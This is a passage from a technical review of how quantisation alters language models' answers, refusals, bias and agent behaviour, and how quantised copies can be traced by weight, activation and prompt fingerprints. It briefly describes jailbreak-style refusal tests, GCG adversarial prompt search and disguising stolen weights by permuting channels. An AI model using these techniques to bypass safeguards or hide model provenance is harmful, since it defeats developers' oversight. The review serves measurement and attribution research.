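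Quantisation may also shrink the margins. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) cites work by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, who found that margins shrink roughly in proportion across 16 models. Proportional shrinkage can't flip a choice by itself because it never changes the margin's sign, but it makes noise more likely to flip the choice. With *s* = 0.25, shrinking the margin of 0.5 by a fifth raises the flip probability from 2.3% to 5.5%.

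### The same accuracy with different answers

A quantised copy can get some questions wrong that the original got right, and others right that the original got wrong. These changes can cancel out in accuracy, which is the number of right answers, but they still lower agreement, which is the number of answers that match the original's.

In one of Shewale and colleagues' tests, quantising a billion-weight reward model to NF4 changed its accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points but flipped 119 of its 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Blagojevich and Sunderland found the same on a larger scale with Cloudflare's Clef, a 27-billion-weight model that picks one option from a fixed list. On 31,275 questions, the 4-bit Q4_K_M copy got six fewer right overall, but 436 answers changed from right to wrong and about 430 from wrong to right. Another 135 or so changed from one wrong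 answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

Other models also change their answers with little change in accuracy. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Flip*, found that 4-bit quantisation flipped 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about images while accuracy barely changed. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that 8-bit quantisation changed about 1% of 307,900 decisions in each of three models, while accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points. But accuracy can also fall, as it did when 4-bit round-to-nearest quantisation flipped 12.3% of the decisions of Shewale and colleagues' smallest reward model and lowered its accuracy by five points.

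Quantisation can also improve a model. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested 8-bit versions of models that match images with text, quantising both weights and activations. In nearly 40% of their evaluations, the quantised model's confidence matched its accuracy better than the original's did. An investigator therefore shouldn't expect a quantised copy to be worse on every measure.

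### How much a model disagrees with itself

Some of these flips could have happened without any quantisation. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how often this happens (the noise floor) on 2,400 decisions by Clef and a smaller version, Clef-flash. They restarted the server, changed the batch size (how many requests it processes together) and switched between programs that run the models, such as vLLM and llama.cpp.

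| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion weights): decisions flipped | Clef (27 billion): decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16 bits | 0% | 0% |
| Restart, vLLM, 16 bits | 0% | 0.17% |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 copy | 0.83% | 0.92% |
| Program, batch size or low-level code, 16 bits | 0.25–0.42% | 0.54–0.67% |
| 16 bits to Q8_0 (8-bit) | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| 16 bits to FP8 (8-bit) | 2.12% | 1.62% |
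| 16 bits to Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| 16 bits to NVFP4 (4-bit) | 5.79% | 5.67% |

On both models, both 4-bit formats flipped clearly more decisions than the noise floor. Q8_0 did not always do so, because restarting the NVFP4 server flipped almost as many decisions as moving from 16 bits to Q8_0. A configuration test based only on these answers could probably detect the 4-bit copies, but a Q8_0 copy would be hard to tell from an unmodified model on a different server.

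Caching is another source of disagreement. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, measured its effect on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools over many steps. At each step, the server can either reuse the stored keys and values from the earlier conversation or recompute them. Both methods should give the same result, but they add numbers in different orders and so round slightly differently. Patodiya ran Qwen2.5-7B through 80 tasks with reuse on and off, always with greedy decoding and one request at a time.

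In the first experiment, caching changed the course of 36.2% of episodes at 16 bits and 75.0% at four bits (Q4_K_M). Each percentage compares a copy of the model with itself, not the 4-bit copy with the original. A more controlled experiment, averaged over ten random task orders, gave 37.4% at 16 bits, 59.5% at eight, 82.5% at four and 77.1% at three. With caching off, repeated runs matched exactly at every bit-width.

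The flips were again concentrated at small margins. In the 4-bit copy, caching changed 22 of the 90 tokens with margins between 0.1 and 0.3, but none of the 8,038 with margins above 3. Near-ties were about equally common at every bit-width, but the median effect of caching on the margins rose from 0.028 at 16 bits to 0.16 at 4 bits.

Most of this increase came from the way llama.cpp computes with quantised weights, rather than from the rounded weights. When Patodiya stored the 4-bit values in a 16-bit file and ran them with the ordinary 16-bit code, caching changed only 33.4% of episodes. Quantisation can therefore raise a model's noise floor, and a configuration test that doesn't account for the cache could wrongly flag a caching difference as a change of weights.

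A model's responses can change with little effect on its accuracy. On 500 school mathematics problems, caching changed 45.4% of the 4-bit copy's responses, but the copy answered 453 problems correctly without caching and 459 with it.

### Tool use from eight bits to two

An agent's task score can hide damage from low precision, because agents often get a chance to correct their mistakes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service tasks at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Gemma-4-31B solved 66.7% of telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits with AWQ, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

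The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, which gave the model chances to recover. If it had allowed only two, the gap between the copies would have been 16.7 points. Nearly all of the 4-bit model's mistakes were ones the original made too, but it made them more often. Only 0.18% of its invalid calls used a name that the original had never invented. A model's characteristic mistakes might therefore survive 4-bit quantisation better than their frequency does. The increase in mistakes was significant in only two of ten combinations of model and task type.

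In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three Polish-language models at precisions as low as two bits. The 67 tasks mostly required the models to call weather tools in the right order. The models used llama.cpp formats, and the names of these formats give only a nominal bit-width. For instance, Q4_K_M took 5.00 bits per weight in Kaya's copies.

| Format | Bielik-Minitron-7B: tasks passed | Bielik-11B: tasks passed | Llama-PLLuM-8B: tasks passed |
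|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 44.8% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| Q6_K | 46.3% | 83.6% | 17.9% |
| Q5_K_M | 52.2% | 74.6% | 10.4% |
| Q4_K_M | 50.7% | 53.7% | 22.4% |
| Q3_K_M | 46.3% | 71.6% | 22.4% |
| Q2_K | 14.9% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

All three models' scores fell sharply between Q3_K_M and Q2_K, but they failed in different ways. In 37 of its 64 failures at Q2_K, Bielik-11B gave a final answer without calling any tool, and nearly all of these answers reported invented weather or alerts. Fifteen of them repeated the 7.5 °C from an example sentence in the model's instructions. The 7B model took a median of four steps per failed task, compared with one for the 11B. PLLuM made much the same mistakes at every bit-width, mainly wrong values and tools called in the wrong order, and at Q2_K it lost most of its few successes.

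The shared drop is better supported than the exact shape of each curve. Bielik-11B's dip at Q4_K_M was no longer statistically significant after Prejzner removed duplicate tasks and corrected for multiple comparisons. Each figure also comes from a single greedy run. When he added random sampling, one of three runs of the 8-bit Bielik-11B passed 8 tasks, while the other two passed 48 and 49. He also made the 7B model's two lowest-precision versions from an 8-bit file instead of the original weights, so the copies were not all made the same way.

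A badly damaged model's behaviour may also be poor evidence of what damaged it. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compares rounding with random noise of matching size in two small models answering multiple-choice questions. At three bits, rounding and noise each reduced both models to chance and left them favouring particular answer positions. Such a preference would be weak evidence that a model had been quantised and even weaker evidence of which model it was.

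### Reasoning that does not stop

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which gives errors more time to build up. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) quantised the weights of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to two bits with GPTQ and left the activations at 16 bits. They allowed the models up to about 32,000 tokens of reasoning per question.

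The 2-bit models often repeated themselves, used up the whole allowance or never closed their reasoning section. Alimaskina and colleagues distinguish path-finding failures, in which the model starts looping before it reaches any answer, from commitment failures, in which it reaches an answer but keeps checking or restating it. Accuracy tended to fall more where looping increased more, with a correlation of −0.85 across combinations of model and benchmark.

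Raising the token limit from 4,000 to 32,000 made the 16-bit Qwen3-32B more accurate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. With the higher limit, the 2-bit copy wrote much more but was hardly more accurate. Each token takes fewer resources to generate at two bits, but the extra tokens can cancel the saving.

The damage varied with the model and the task. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the 2-bit 32B model scored 65.0% and the 8B model 17.2%. The 32B model stayed close to its 16-bit accuracy on easier tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even the 8B model did better than in Zhou and colleagues' test of factual recall, where a 2-bit copy of the same base model failed completely. The two tests may measure different abilities, or the 2-bit copies may differ in quality.

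Alimaskina and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy with software that detects loops and then either accepts an earlier answer or hands the problem to the 16-bit model. This raised the 2-bit 8B model's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%, though some of the gain came from problems that the 16-bit model solved.

Long, unfinished reasoning could be a sign that a provider is serving a 2-bit model, but it is far from proof, because full-precision reasoning models can also keep checking an answer they have already found.

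### Refusals

A model's character includes what it refuses, which stereotypes it repeats and how it speaks to users. Developers shape much of this after the main training, and they usually test it at full precision. Quantisation can make a model refuse either more or less often.

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B at four bits, using round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights. In one test, Kaya gave each model a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to continue. The share of replies that another model judged harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2% for Qwen2.5-3B, with no significant change in the other two. In a second test, the models wrote their entire replies to prompts designed to get round their refusals. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, while the other two again showed no significant change. The 4-bit Llama also refused more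 harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

Individual refusals are unstable, which makes small comparisons unreliable. In Kaya's first test, 8-bit quantisation changed the judged label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, but overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how refusals vary with random seed and temperature. Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

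Kaya also tested whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffled and random versions of the rounding error moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but these shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the shift, and scaling the error changed the shift roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding. Llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, shifted neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B.

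This may explain why audits have produced different results. Kaya cites one by Kadadekar (2026) in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some AWQ, GPTQ and 2-bit to 3-bit llama.cpp copies, but by no more than 3 in any Q4_K_M copy. A refusal rate might help identify a particular quantised copy that an investigator already has, but it isn't a reliable way to tell the bit-width of an unknown one.

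### Bias, truthfulness and tone

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models questions about people from different social groups. The text never gave enough information to answer, so the right choice was always "unknown". They quantised only the weights and asked each question five times at each bit-width. The table covers only the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer, and shows the share on which a quantised copy chose it at least once.

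| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |

Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity at three bits but almost three times Qwen's share of newly stereotyped answers, so perplexity was a poor predictor of how often answers became stereotyped.

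The table leaves out questions that already had a stereotyped answer, so it can only show movement towards stereotypes. The models chose the stereotype less often at three bits on questions where they had chosen it consistently at 16 bits. The overall rate of stereotyped answers still rose, from 17.5% to 24.2%, while "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

Rath and Maliakkal interpret this as a loss of the learned ability to say "I don't know", which exposes older stereotypes. But random guessing could explain much of the change. With three options, replacing about 31% of the answers with random ones would produce the same fall in "unknown" answers and raise the stereotyped share to about 22%. Guessing can't explain everything, because Mistral at three bits chose the stereotype more often than the one time in three expected by chance. The experiment had no matched-noise control like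 Kaya's to separate the effect of rounding from that of general damage.

There is less evidence on truthfulness. *HiFA4* (2026) reports that 4-bit attention calculations narrowed the margins on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, even on questions that the model still answered correctly. Those answers may flip more easily under further disturbance. Bielik-11B failed more clearly when it invented weather reports at Q2_K, although it had already stopped doing the task.

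There are no results yet on how low precision affects tone and expressed distress, only a detailed study plan. The plan, published before the experiments began, is to run Qwen3-4B at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits, repeatedly reject its work, and have another model score its replies for frustration. The main analysis will exclude any copy whose perplexity is more than 1.5 times the original's, because the scoring model might mistake garbled text for distress.

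## Can a model still be recognised from its weights and internal activity?

An investigator who has a suspect model's files can compare its weights and activations with the original's, without relying on its answers. Rounding changes nearly every weight, but each new value still depends on the old one. A single matrix in a large model holds millions of weights, so even a weak resemblance across all of them is unlikely to be a coincidence.

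### How much resemblance rounding leaves

The simplest comparison writes out the two models' weights as two long lists, w and ŵ, and takes their cosine similarity:

cos(w, ŵ) = Σ wᵢŵᵢ / (‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖)

Suppose the original weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and rounding keeps only their signs. Each rounded weight ŵᵢ is then +1 or −1, so its product with the original weight is that weight's magnitude, which averages σ√(2/π). Dividing this average by the root-mean-square sizes of the original and rounded weights, σ and 1, gives a cosine similarity of √(2/π), or about 0.80.

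The crude 2-bit rounding described earlier preserves less, because only the 4.55% of weights beyond 2σ stay nonzero. The magnitudes of those weights, summed and divided by the number of weights in the whole matrix, come to 0.108σ. If each nonzero rounded weight has a magnitude of 1, the root-mean-square size of the rounded weights is √0.0455, or 0.213. The cosine between the original and rounded weights is 0.108 / 0.213, or about 0.51.

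| Rounding of bell-curve weights | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|
| Best four values (2 bits) | 0.94 |
| Best three values (ternary) | 0.90 |
| Signs only (1 bit) | 0.80 |
| Crude 2-bit rounding | 0.51 |

The cosine between two unrelated matrices averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n for n weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so the standard deviation is about 0.00024, and a cosine of 0.51 is roughly 2,000 times as large. A single row of 4,096 weights would be enough for a match, because the standard deviation would still be only 0.016.

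These figures are calculations that assume the weights follow a bell curve and the copy keeps each weight in its original place. They fit the one measurement mentioned so far, Duan's cosine of 0.98 for a 4-bit copy of Gemma. GPTQ may leave a somewhat lower cosine than plain rounding, because it moves some weights further from their original values to preserve the layer's output.

A network whose weights had a cosine of only 0.51 with the originals would probably not work. If its layers fed straight into one another and their errors were independent, the cosine between its activations and the correct ones would be 0.51 after one layer, 0.26 after two and 0.03 after five. The residual stream makes a real language model more complicated, but Zhou and colleagues' 2-bit copies did lose the signal in their early layers. A comparison of weights checks each matrix separately, so the errors don't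 build up, and a copy that can no longer answer a question could still be easy to trace.

### Comparing weights in practice

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares weights without downloading the whole model. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix it samples. A fixed formula uses the matrix's role and layer to choose the blocks, so the tool reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape.

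Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on a copy of Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format with a nominal four bits per weight. The tool read 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file and converted the stored integers back to ordinary numbers. The cosine similarity was 0.998 with the 16-bit original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can also read llama.cpp files with fewer bits, but they give no cosine similarities for those.

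The tool cannot yet unpack the 4-bit integers in GPTQ and AWQ files. It gave no verdict for a GPTQ copy, although it ranked the right parent first using the parts it could read. This copy did not count towards the main benchmark result, in which the tool separated 13 derived models from 107 unrelated pairs without an error.

The tool is much better at finding a model's parent than at working out what happened to the model afterwards. At Q4 and below, rounding changes the cosine by about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool may label a quantised copy as a fine-tuned model even though it finds the right parent. It made the opposite mistake with Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, where the cosine was 0.9998 and the tool found the right parent but called the model a quantised copy.

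### Reordered, rotated and rescaled weights

Comparing weights directly fails when the copy stores them in different places. In the first section's example, 2-bit rounding turned the weights 0.9, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.05 into 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. The cosine between the original and rounded lists is 0.94, whereas the cosine between the original list and the same four weights in reverse order, without rounding, is −0.18.

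Someone can disguise a copied network by reordering its channels, and it will work just as well if every layer uses the same new order. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made two disguised copies of Llama-2-7B that worked like the original. Direct cosine similarity to the original fell to 0.39 for the copy with reordered weights and 0.60 for the one with rescaled weights.

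Quantisation software can cause the same problem unintentionally. The program that converts models to llama.cpp's format reorders some attention weights in Llama-type models, and modelDNA has to reverse this before comparing the weights. Methods such as QuaRot and FidelityQ rotate the weights before rounding them, and the rotation replaces each weight with a mixture of many others. If the file keeps the rotated weights, their cosine similarity with the originals can be close to zero at any bit-width. An investigator then has to find and undo the rotation, or measure something that rotation doesn't change.

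### Singular values

A matrix turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, and its singular values determine the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. Reordering or rotating the channels turns the ellipsoid without changing those lengths. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses this property to build a fingerprint from the attention weights. In each layer, a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K together determine how much attention each token gives to the others.

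1. For each of the first eight layers, SELF computes two products, A = W_Q W_Kᵀ and B = W_Qᵀ W_K.
2. Suppose someone has reordered the channels with a permutation matrix P and also mixed the columns with an invertible matrix C. To keep the model's behaviour the same, the new matrices must be P W_Q C and P W_K C⁻ᵀ.
3. In the first product C cancels out, which leaves P A Pᵀ. This matrix has the same singular values as A.
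4. In the second product P cancels out, which leaves Cᵀ B C⁻ᵀ. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as B. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions that it doesn't turn.)
5. SELF keeps the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each layer and scales each list to length one. The fingerprint of the whole model is 4,096 numbers.
6. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their fingerprints. A distance below 24 counts as a match.

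The same algebra works if P is a rotation. It does not work for the channel scaling in AWQ and SmoothQuant, which multiplies the rows of both matrices by a set of factors S. This turns A into S A S, which has different singular values. If the software has put the inverse factors into the normalisation step just before the attention weights, an investigator could cancel S by multiplying that step's scales into the weights of both models. Neither SELF nor GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer*, includes this correction.

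In the main test of SELF, models derived from Llama-2-7B or Qwen2.5-7B were at distances below 21 from their originals, while unrelated models were above 34. Quantised copies were very close to their originals, at 0.0156 for Llama-2-7B and 0.0041 for Qwen2.5-7B. But each figure is the same at 4 bits and at 8, which is hard to explain because, with round-to-nearest, a 4-bit step is about 18 times as large as an 8-bit step and should move the singular values further.

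The distances are also no larger than numerical error alone can produce. Mixing the columns of OPT-1.3B's attention weights would leave the fingerprint unchanged in exact arithmetic, but Zhang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.0259 after doing so. The quantised files may have kept the attention weights at higher precision, or the software may have compared something other than the rounded values. The paper doesn't name the quantisation method, so these results are only weak evidence that SELF survives 4-bit rounding.

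There is better evidence that SELF can survive other large changes. CodeLlama-7B, which Meta made by training Llama-2-7B on another 500 billion tokens, was at a distance of 12.7. A heavily pruned version of Llama-2-7B only just counted as a match, at 23.3.

The cosine calculation's large safety margin does not carry over to singular values. By Weyl's inequality, rounding moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the error. With crude 2-bit rounding, the error has 86% of the weights' variance, so this bound allows very large changes. A spectrum (the list of singular values) also contains much less information than the weights. Two unrelated random matrices of the same size have almost the same spectrum after scaling, so SELF can tell models apart only by what training added to that random pattern.

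GhostSpec also uses singular values, taken from the query–key product and a similar product of two other attention matrices. It can match layers between models with different numbers of layers. It gave the two disguised copies of Llama-2-7B a similarity of 0.98, but Wang and colleagues did not test a quantised model.

A high similarity score is hard to interpret on its own. In July 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GhostSpec gave the two models a similarity of 0.93, but it also gave 0.78 to Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies and have no documented connection. Wang and colleagues describe the Pangu result as a potential connection that needs further evidence.

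### Which model came first?

A match between two models doesn't show which one derives from the other. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third related model, the witness, to find out. It treats each model's weights as a point in space and looks at the directions from one model to the other two.

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually move away from it in unrelated directions, so the cosine between the directions from the parent to its two children is near zero. The cosine is higher when measured from one child, because the directions to the parent and to the other child both include a step back towards the parent. If the two children moved equally far in unrelated directions, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In 16 families of language models, the cosine averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from a child. Choosing the model with the lower cosine identified the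 parent in 95.3% of decisions with one witness.

Li and colleagues tested quantisation only at eight bits, using one scale for each matrix and converting the weights back before comparing them. When they quantised every model in three families, the test identified the parent in 423 of 436 decisions, or 97.0%. In another experiment they quantised only the child, and accuracy rose from 94.0% to 99.25%. The child's rounding error affects both directions measured from the child in the same way, making them more alike, but it affects only one of the directions measured from the parent.

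The same geometry implies that quantising only the parent could reverse the answer, though the experiments don't cover this case. If the rounding error is unrelated to the changes from fine-tuning, and the two children changed equally, the test picks the wrong model once the error is larger than those changes. This could easily happen at four bits. The rounding error in Duan's 4-bit Gemma was 21.4% of the weights' size, while the cosine of 0.9998 for Nous-Hermes implies that fine-tuning changed its weights by only about 2%. An investigator with only a 4-bit copy of the parent should therefore not trust this test to show which model came first.

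### Fingerprints from activations

Other methods run the same text through two models and compare their activations. Reordering the weights doesn't affect these methods, because it doesn't change how the model responds to a text, but the choice of text does. REEF, a method from 2024, compares how a set of texts relate to one another in the two models' activations. Zhang, Xu and Zheng used it to compare Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models. The similarities were between 0.19 and 0.25 on questions from TruthfulQA but between 0.59 and 0.68 on sentences from SST2, a collection of film reviews, so a threshold that suits one set of texts could produce false matches on another.

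Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, look at how attention changes when changing one word reverses a sentence's meaning, as in "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". They subtract one attention pattern from the other in every layer and keep the three largest singular values of each difference. With 60 sentence pairs, six models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B each had a similarity to it above 0.98, even after training on up to 700 billion more tokens.

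*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, it applies the output layer to the residual stream two layers before the end, as the logit lens does, and records the 20 highest-scoring tokens. To compare two models, it divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one, then averages over the prompts.

An 8-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 0.92 against the 16-bit original, and a 4-bit copy scored 0.85. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.82, which means about 18 of the 20 tokens matched. Models with no documented relationship averaged 0.22, or about seven matching tokens. The paper doesn't name the quantisation methods.

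It would be easy to link these copies to the right family, but harder to identify the exact original. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.81 against each other, so a 4-bit copy was hardly closer to its original than the base model was to the instruction-tuned version.

TokenPrint might also work as a configuration fingerprint. Running the same model with 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic gave a score of 0.98, so even the 8-bit copy's 0.92 is a visible drop. But Wu and colleagues tested only three quantised copies, too few to set a threshold.

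A high score does not prove that one model inherited another's weights. Pythia models of different sizes, which were trained on the same data but share no weights, averaged 0.48 with each other. Three fine-tuned models averaged only 0.39 with the models they came from.

TokenPrint can also work with less access to the model. Its performance can be measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. For pairs from the same family, AUC was 0.90 using the model's final output and 0.87 using only its five most likely tokens, which some services reveal.

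### Traces of the random start

Before training, software fills a network with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SeedPrints* that these numbers leave a faint trace in the finished model. They gave an untrained model 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded its most likely next token each time. About 20% of the tokens accounted for 80% of its predictions. Changing the seed changed which tokens the model predicted most often.

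Training hides most of this pattern. The correlation between the preferences of the untrained and trained models was only about 0.006, but still above chance. SeedPrints detects the pattern by combining many measurements. It feeds random numbers into both models in place of text, then finds the output positions with the lowest average values in each. For every position on both lists, it measures how closely the two models' values rise and fall together across the same inputs. A statistical test then compares these correlations with those from random numbers.

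Tong and colleagues trained small models from four seeds on the same text in the same order. The test matched every trained model to its own starting point and found no significant match between any model and another seed's starting point. It also recognised a descendant model after further training on computer code, which four other methods failed to do.

### The quantised models in LeaFBench

Tong and colleagues also ran SeedPrints on LeaFBench, a 2025 benchmark by Shao and colleagues for testing whether one language model derives from another. They used 58 models from six families. They treated the base model and its instruction-tuned version in each family as originals, and compared each of these 12 originals with all 58 models, which gives 696 pairs. The benchmark groups the derived models by how developers made them, and one group contains quantised copies. The table gives AUC for three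 of the six groups.

| Method | What it compares | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| ICS | Products of weights that reordering doesn't change | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| SeedPrints | Outputs or final activations on random input | 1.000 | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| REEF | Activations on the same text | 0.996 | 0.873 | 0.871 |
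| Gradient | Slopes of the kind that training uses | 0.864 | 0.745 | 0.697 |

Tong and colleagues suggest that quantisation easily disturbs the detailed computations that REEF and the gradient method rely on, while the other three methods use more stable properties. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. SeedPrints also has to run the model, yet it separated the quantised copies perfectly. REEF did equally badly on unquantised fine-tuned models. Its AUC also varied between families, from about 0.7 for Llama-2 to 1.0 for Llama-3.1, so part of the drop may come from unrelated models with high scores.

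The perfect result for SeedPrints also doesn't show that the trace of the random initialisation survived quantisation. A quantised copy shares all of the original's training as well as its initialisation, so their outputs on random input would probably be correlated even if the initialisation had left no trace.

The table also groups all quantised copies together, so it doesn't show how performance changes with bit-width. SELF's results on a larger set of 65 LeaFBench models have the same limitation. At a 1% false positive rate, SELF recognised 97.9% of derived models and REEF recognised 62.7%.

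### Would activations fail before weights at two bits?

None of these methods has a published score for a copy identified as 2-bit or 3-bit. Zhou and colleagues' measurements suggest that fingerprints from activations would fail in a collapsed copy. Their 2-bit copies spread attention widely and had almost none of the original's main activation patterns, which would leave ATTNDIFF and REEF with little to compare. TokenPrint could falsely match two unrelated models if both had collapsed into predicting "the" and full stops, because their lists of tokens would be similar. According to the cosine calculation, the weights of the 2-bit copies should still match the original's unless someone has reordered or rotated them.

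For a good 2-bit copy, the order could be reversed. FidelityQ's 2-bit version of LLaMA-2-7B still predicts text fairly well, so it must predict many of the same tokens as the original. TokenPrint might well recognise it, but a direct comparison of weights might fail because FidelityQ rotates the weights before rounding them.

An experiment could settle this by applying both kinds of test to collapsed and working 2-bit copies of the same model. It would also need 2-bit copies of unrelated models to check whether heavy rounding makes different models look alike.

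## Do a model's natural habits of output survive low precision?

An investigator who can only send prompts to a suspect model has to identify it from its replies. Every trained model has habits that could serve as a lineage fingerprint, such as the number it tends to give when asked for a random one. But replies are more fragile evidence than weights, because rounding can change which tokens the model outputs.

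### Prompts optimised for one model

Some methods search for prompts that make only one model and its copies give a particular response. ProFLingo, from 2024, looks for a string of characters that makes the model give a chosen answer to the question that follows. The search needs the original model's weights, but to test a suspect model, the owner only has to send it the prompts and count the chosen answers.

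Two later methods, RAFP and LLMPrint, search for prompts with an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another that lowers the loss, which measures how far the prompt is from the goal.

Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, use prompts that almost nobody would write:

1. They build a 32-token prompt from random tokens and tokens to which the model gives a very low probability.
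2. They record the model's greedy reply, which is nine tokens long.
3. GCG changes the prompt to make that reply as probable as possible, both in the original model and in fine-tuned versions of it.
4. The owner sends the finished prompts to a suspect model and counts how many of the recorded replies come back.

Fine-tuning data rarely contains such prompts, so Tsai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning barely changes the replies. In their tests on four models with 7 to 13 billion weights, 93% to 100% of the fingerprints survived fine-tuning. The argument doesn't extend to quantisation, which changes the weights whether or not a prompt is rare. Calibrated methods might even preserve the replies to rare prompts less well than those to common ones, because they choose the rounding to suit ordinary sample text.

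RAFP still recognised 8-bit copies made with QLoRA, a fine-tuning method that stores the model at low precision. At four bits, RAFP's detection rate and the copies' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both fell sharply. Tsai and colleagues point out that the lower scores make such a copy less valuable to a thief.

LLMPrint, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, introduced, works with pairs of words such as "lion" and "tiger". Each prompt tells the model to output a random word and then adds 20 tokens chosen by GCG. One part of the loss concerns the margin *m*, the logit of the first word minus the logit of the second:

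L = −log σ(*m*) + α|*m*|

Here σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)). The first term falls as the model's preference for the first word grows, and the second term penalises a large margin. The loss also penalises prompts for which all the other tokens together are more likely than the first word, so the model usually answers with one of the pair.

The constant α determines how close the two words end up. Setting the slope of L to zero puts its minimum at *m* = ln((1 − α)/α), which is about 2.2 for α = 0.1 and zero for α = 0.5, the value that Hu and colleagues used. The real prompts will miss this minimum because GCG can only swap whole tokens and stops after 1,000 steps, but the default α of 0.5 still pushes the two words towards a tie.

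To test a suspect model, the investigator sends it each of 300 prompts 100 times and notes which word of the pair comes up more often. This gives one bit per prompt, and the investigator compares the 300 bits with the original model's. The suspect counts as a copy if its agreement with the original is at least 1.64 standard deviations above the average for 13 unrelated models.

### Why use near-ties in a lineage fingerprint?

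Near-ties seem a poor choice for a fingerprint because rounding flips them first, but an answer with a wide margin is often one that many models share. Nearly every capable model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", so that completion is no evidence of a copy's origin.

Hu and colleagues measured this trade-off on fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B. With a very small α, the prompts moved away from the tie and more unrelated models matched, while a very large α brought the prompts too close to the tie and the test missed more derived models. With prompts that aimed for one target word instead of comparing two, the test recognised 98.9% of the derived models but wrongly matched 86.3% of the unrelated ones.

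Near-ties can still identify a copy because there are so many of them. If each of the 300 bits had a 31% chance of flipping, which the earlier formula gives for a margin of 0.5 and noise of 1, a copy would match its original on about 69% of them. Random guessing would match about 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, so the copy's score would be more than six standard deviations above chance.

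Hu and colleagues collected 230 quantised copies of five models in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. LLMPrint recognised between 81.2% and 98.4% of each model's copies from their replies alone, with false positive rates of at most 1.2%. Hu and colleagues don't give the copies' bit-widths, and GGUF files range from eight bits down to two or less, so this isn't evidence about four bits in particular. LLMPrint missed four of the 24 Llama-3-8B copies, but it's unclear whether those had the fewest bits.

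### How often each short answer comes up

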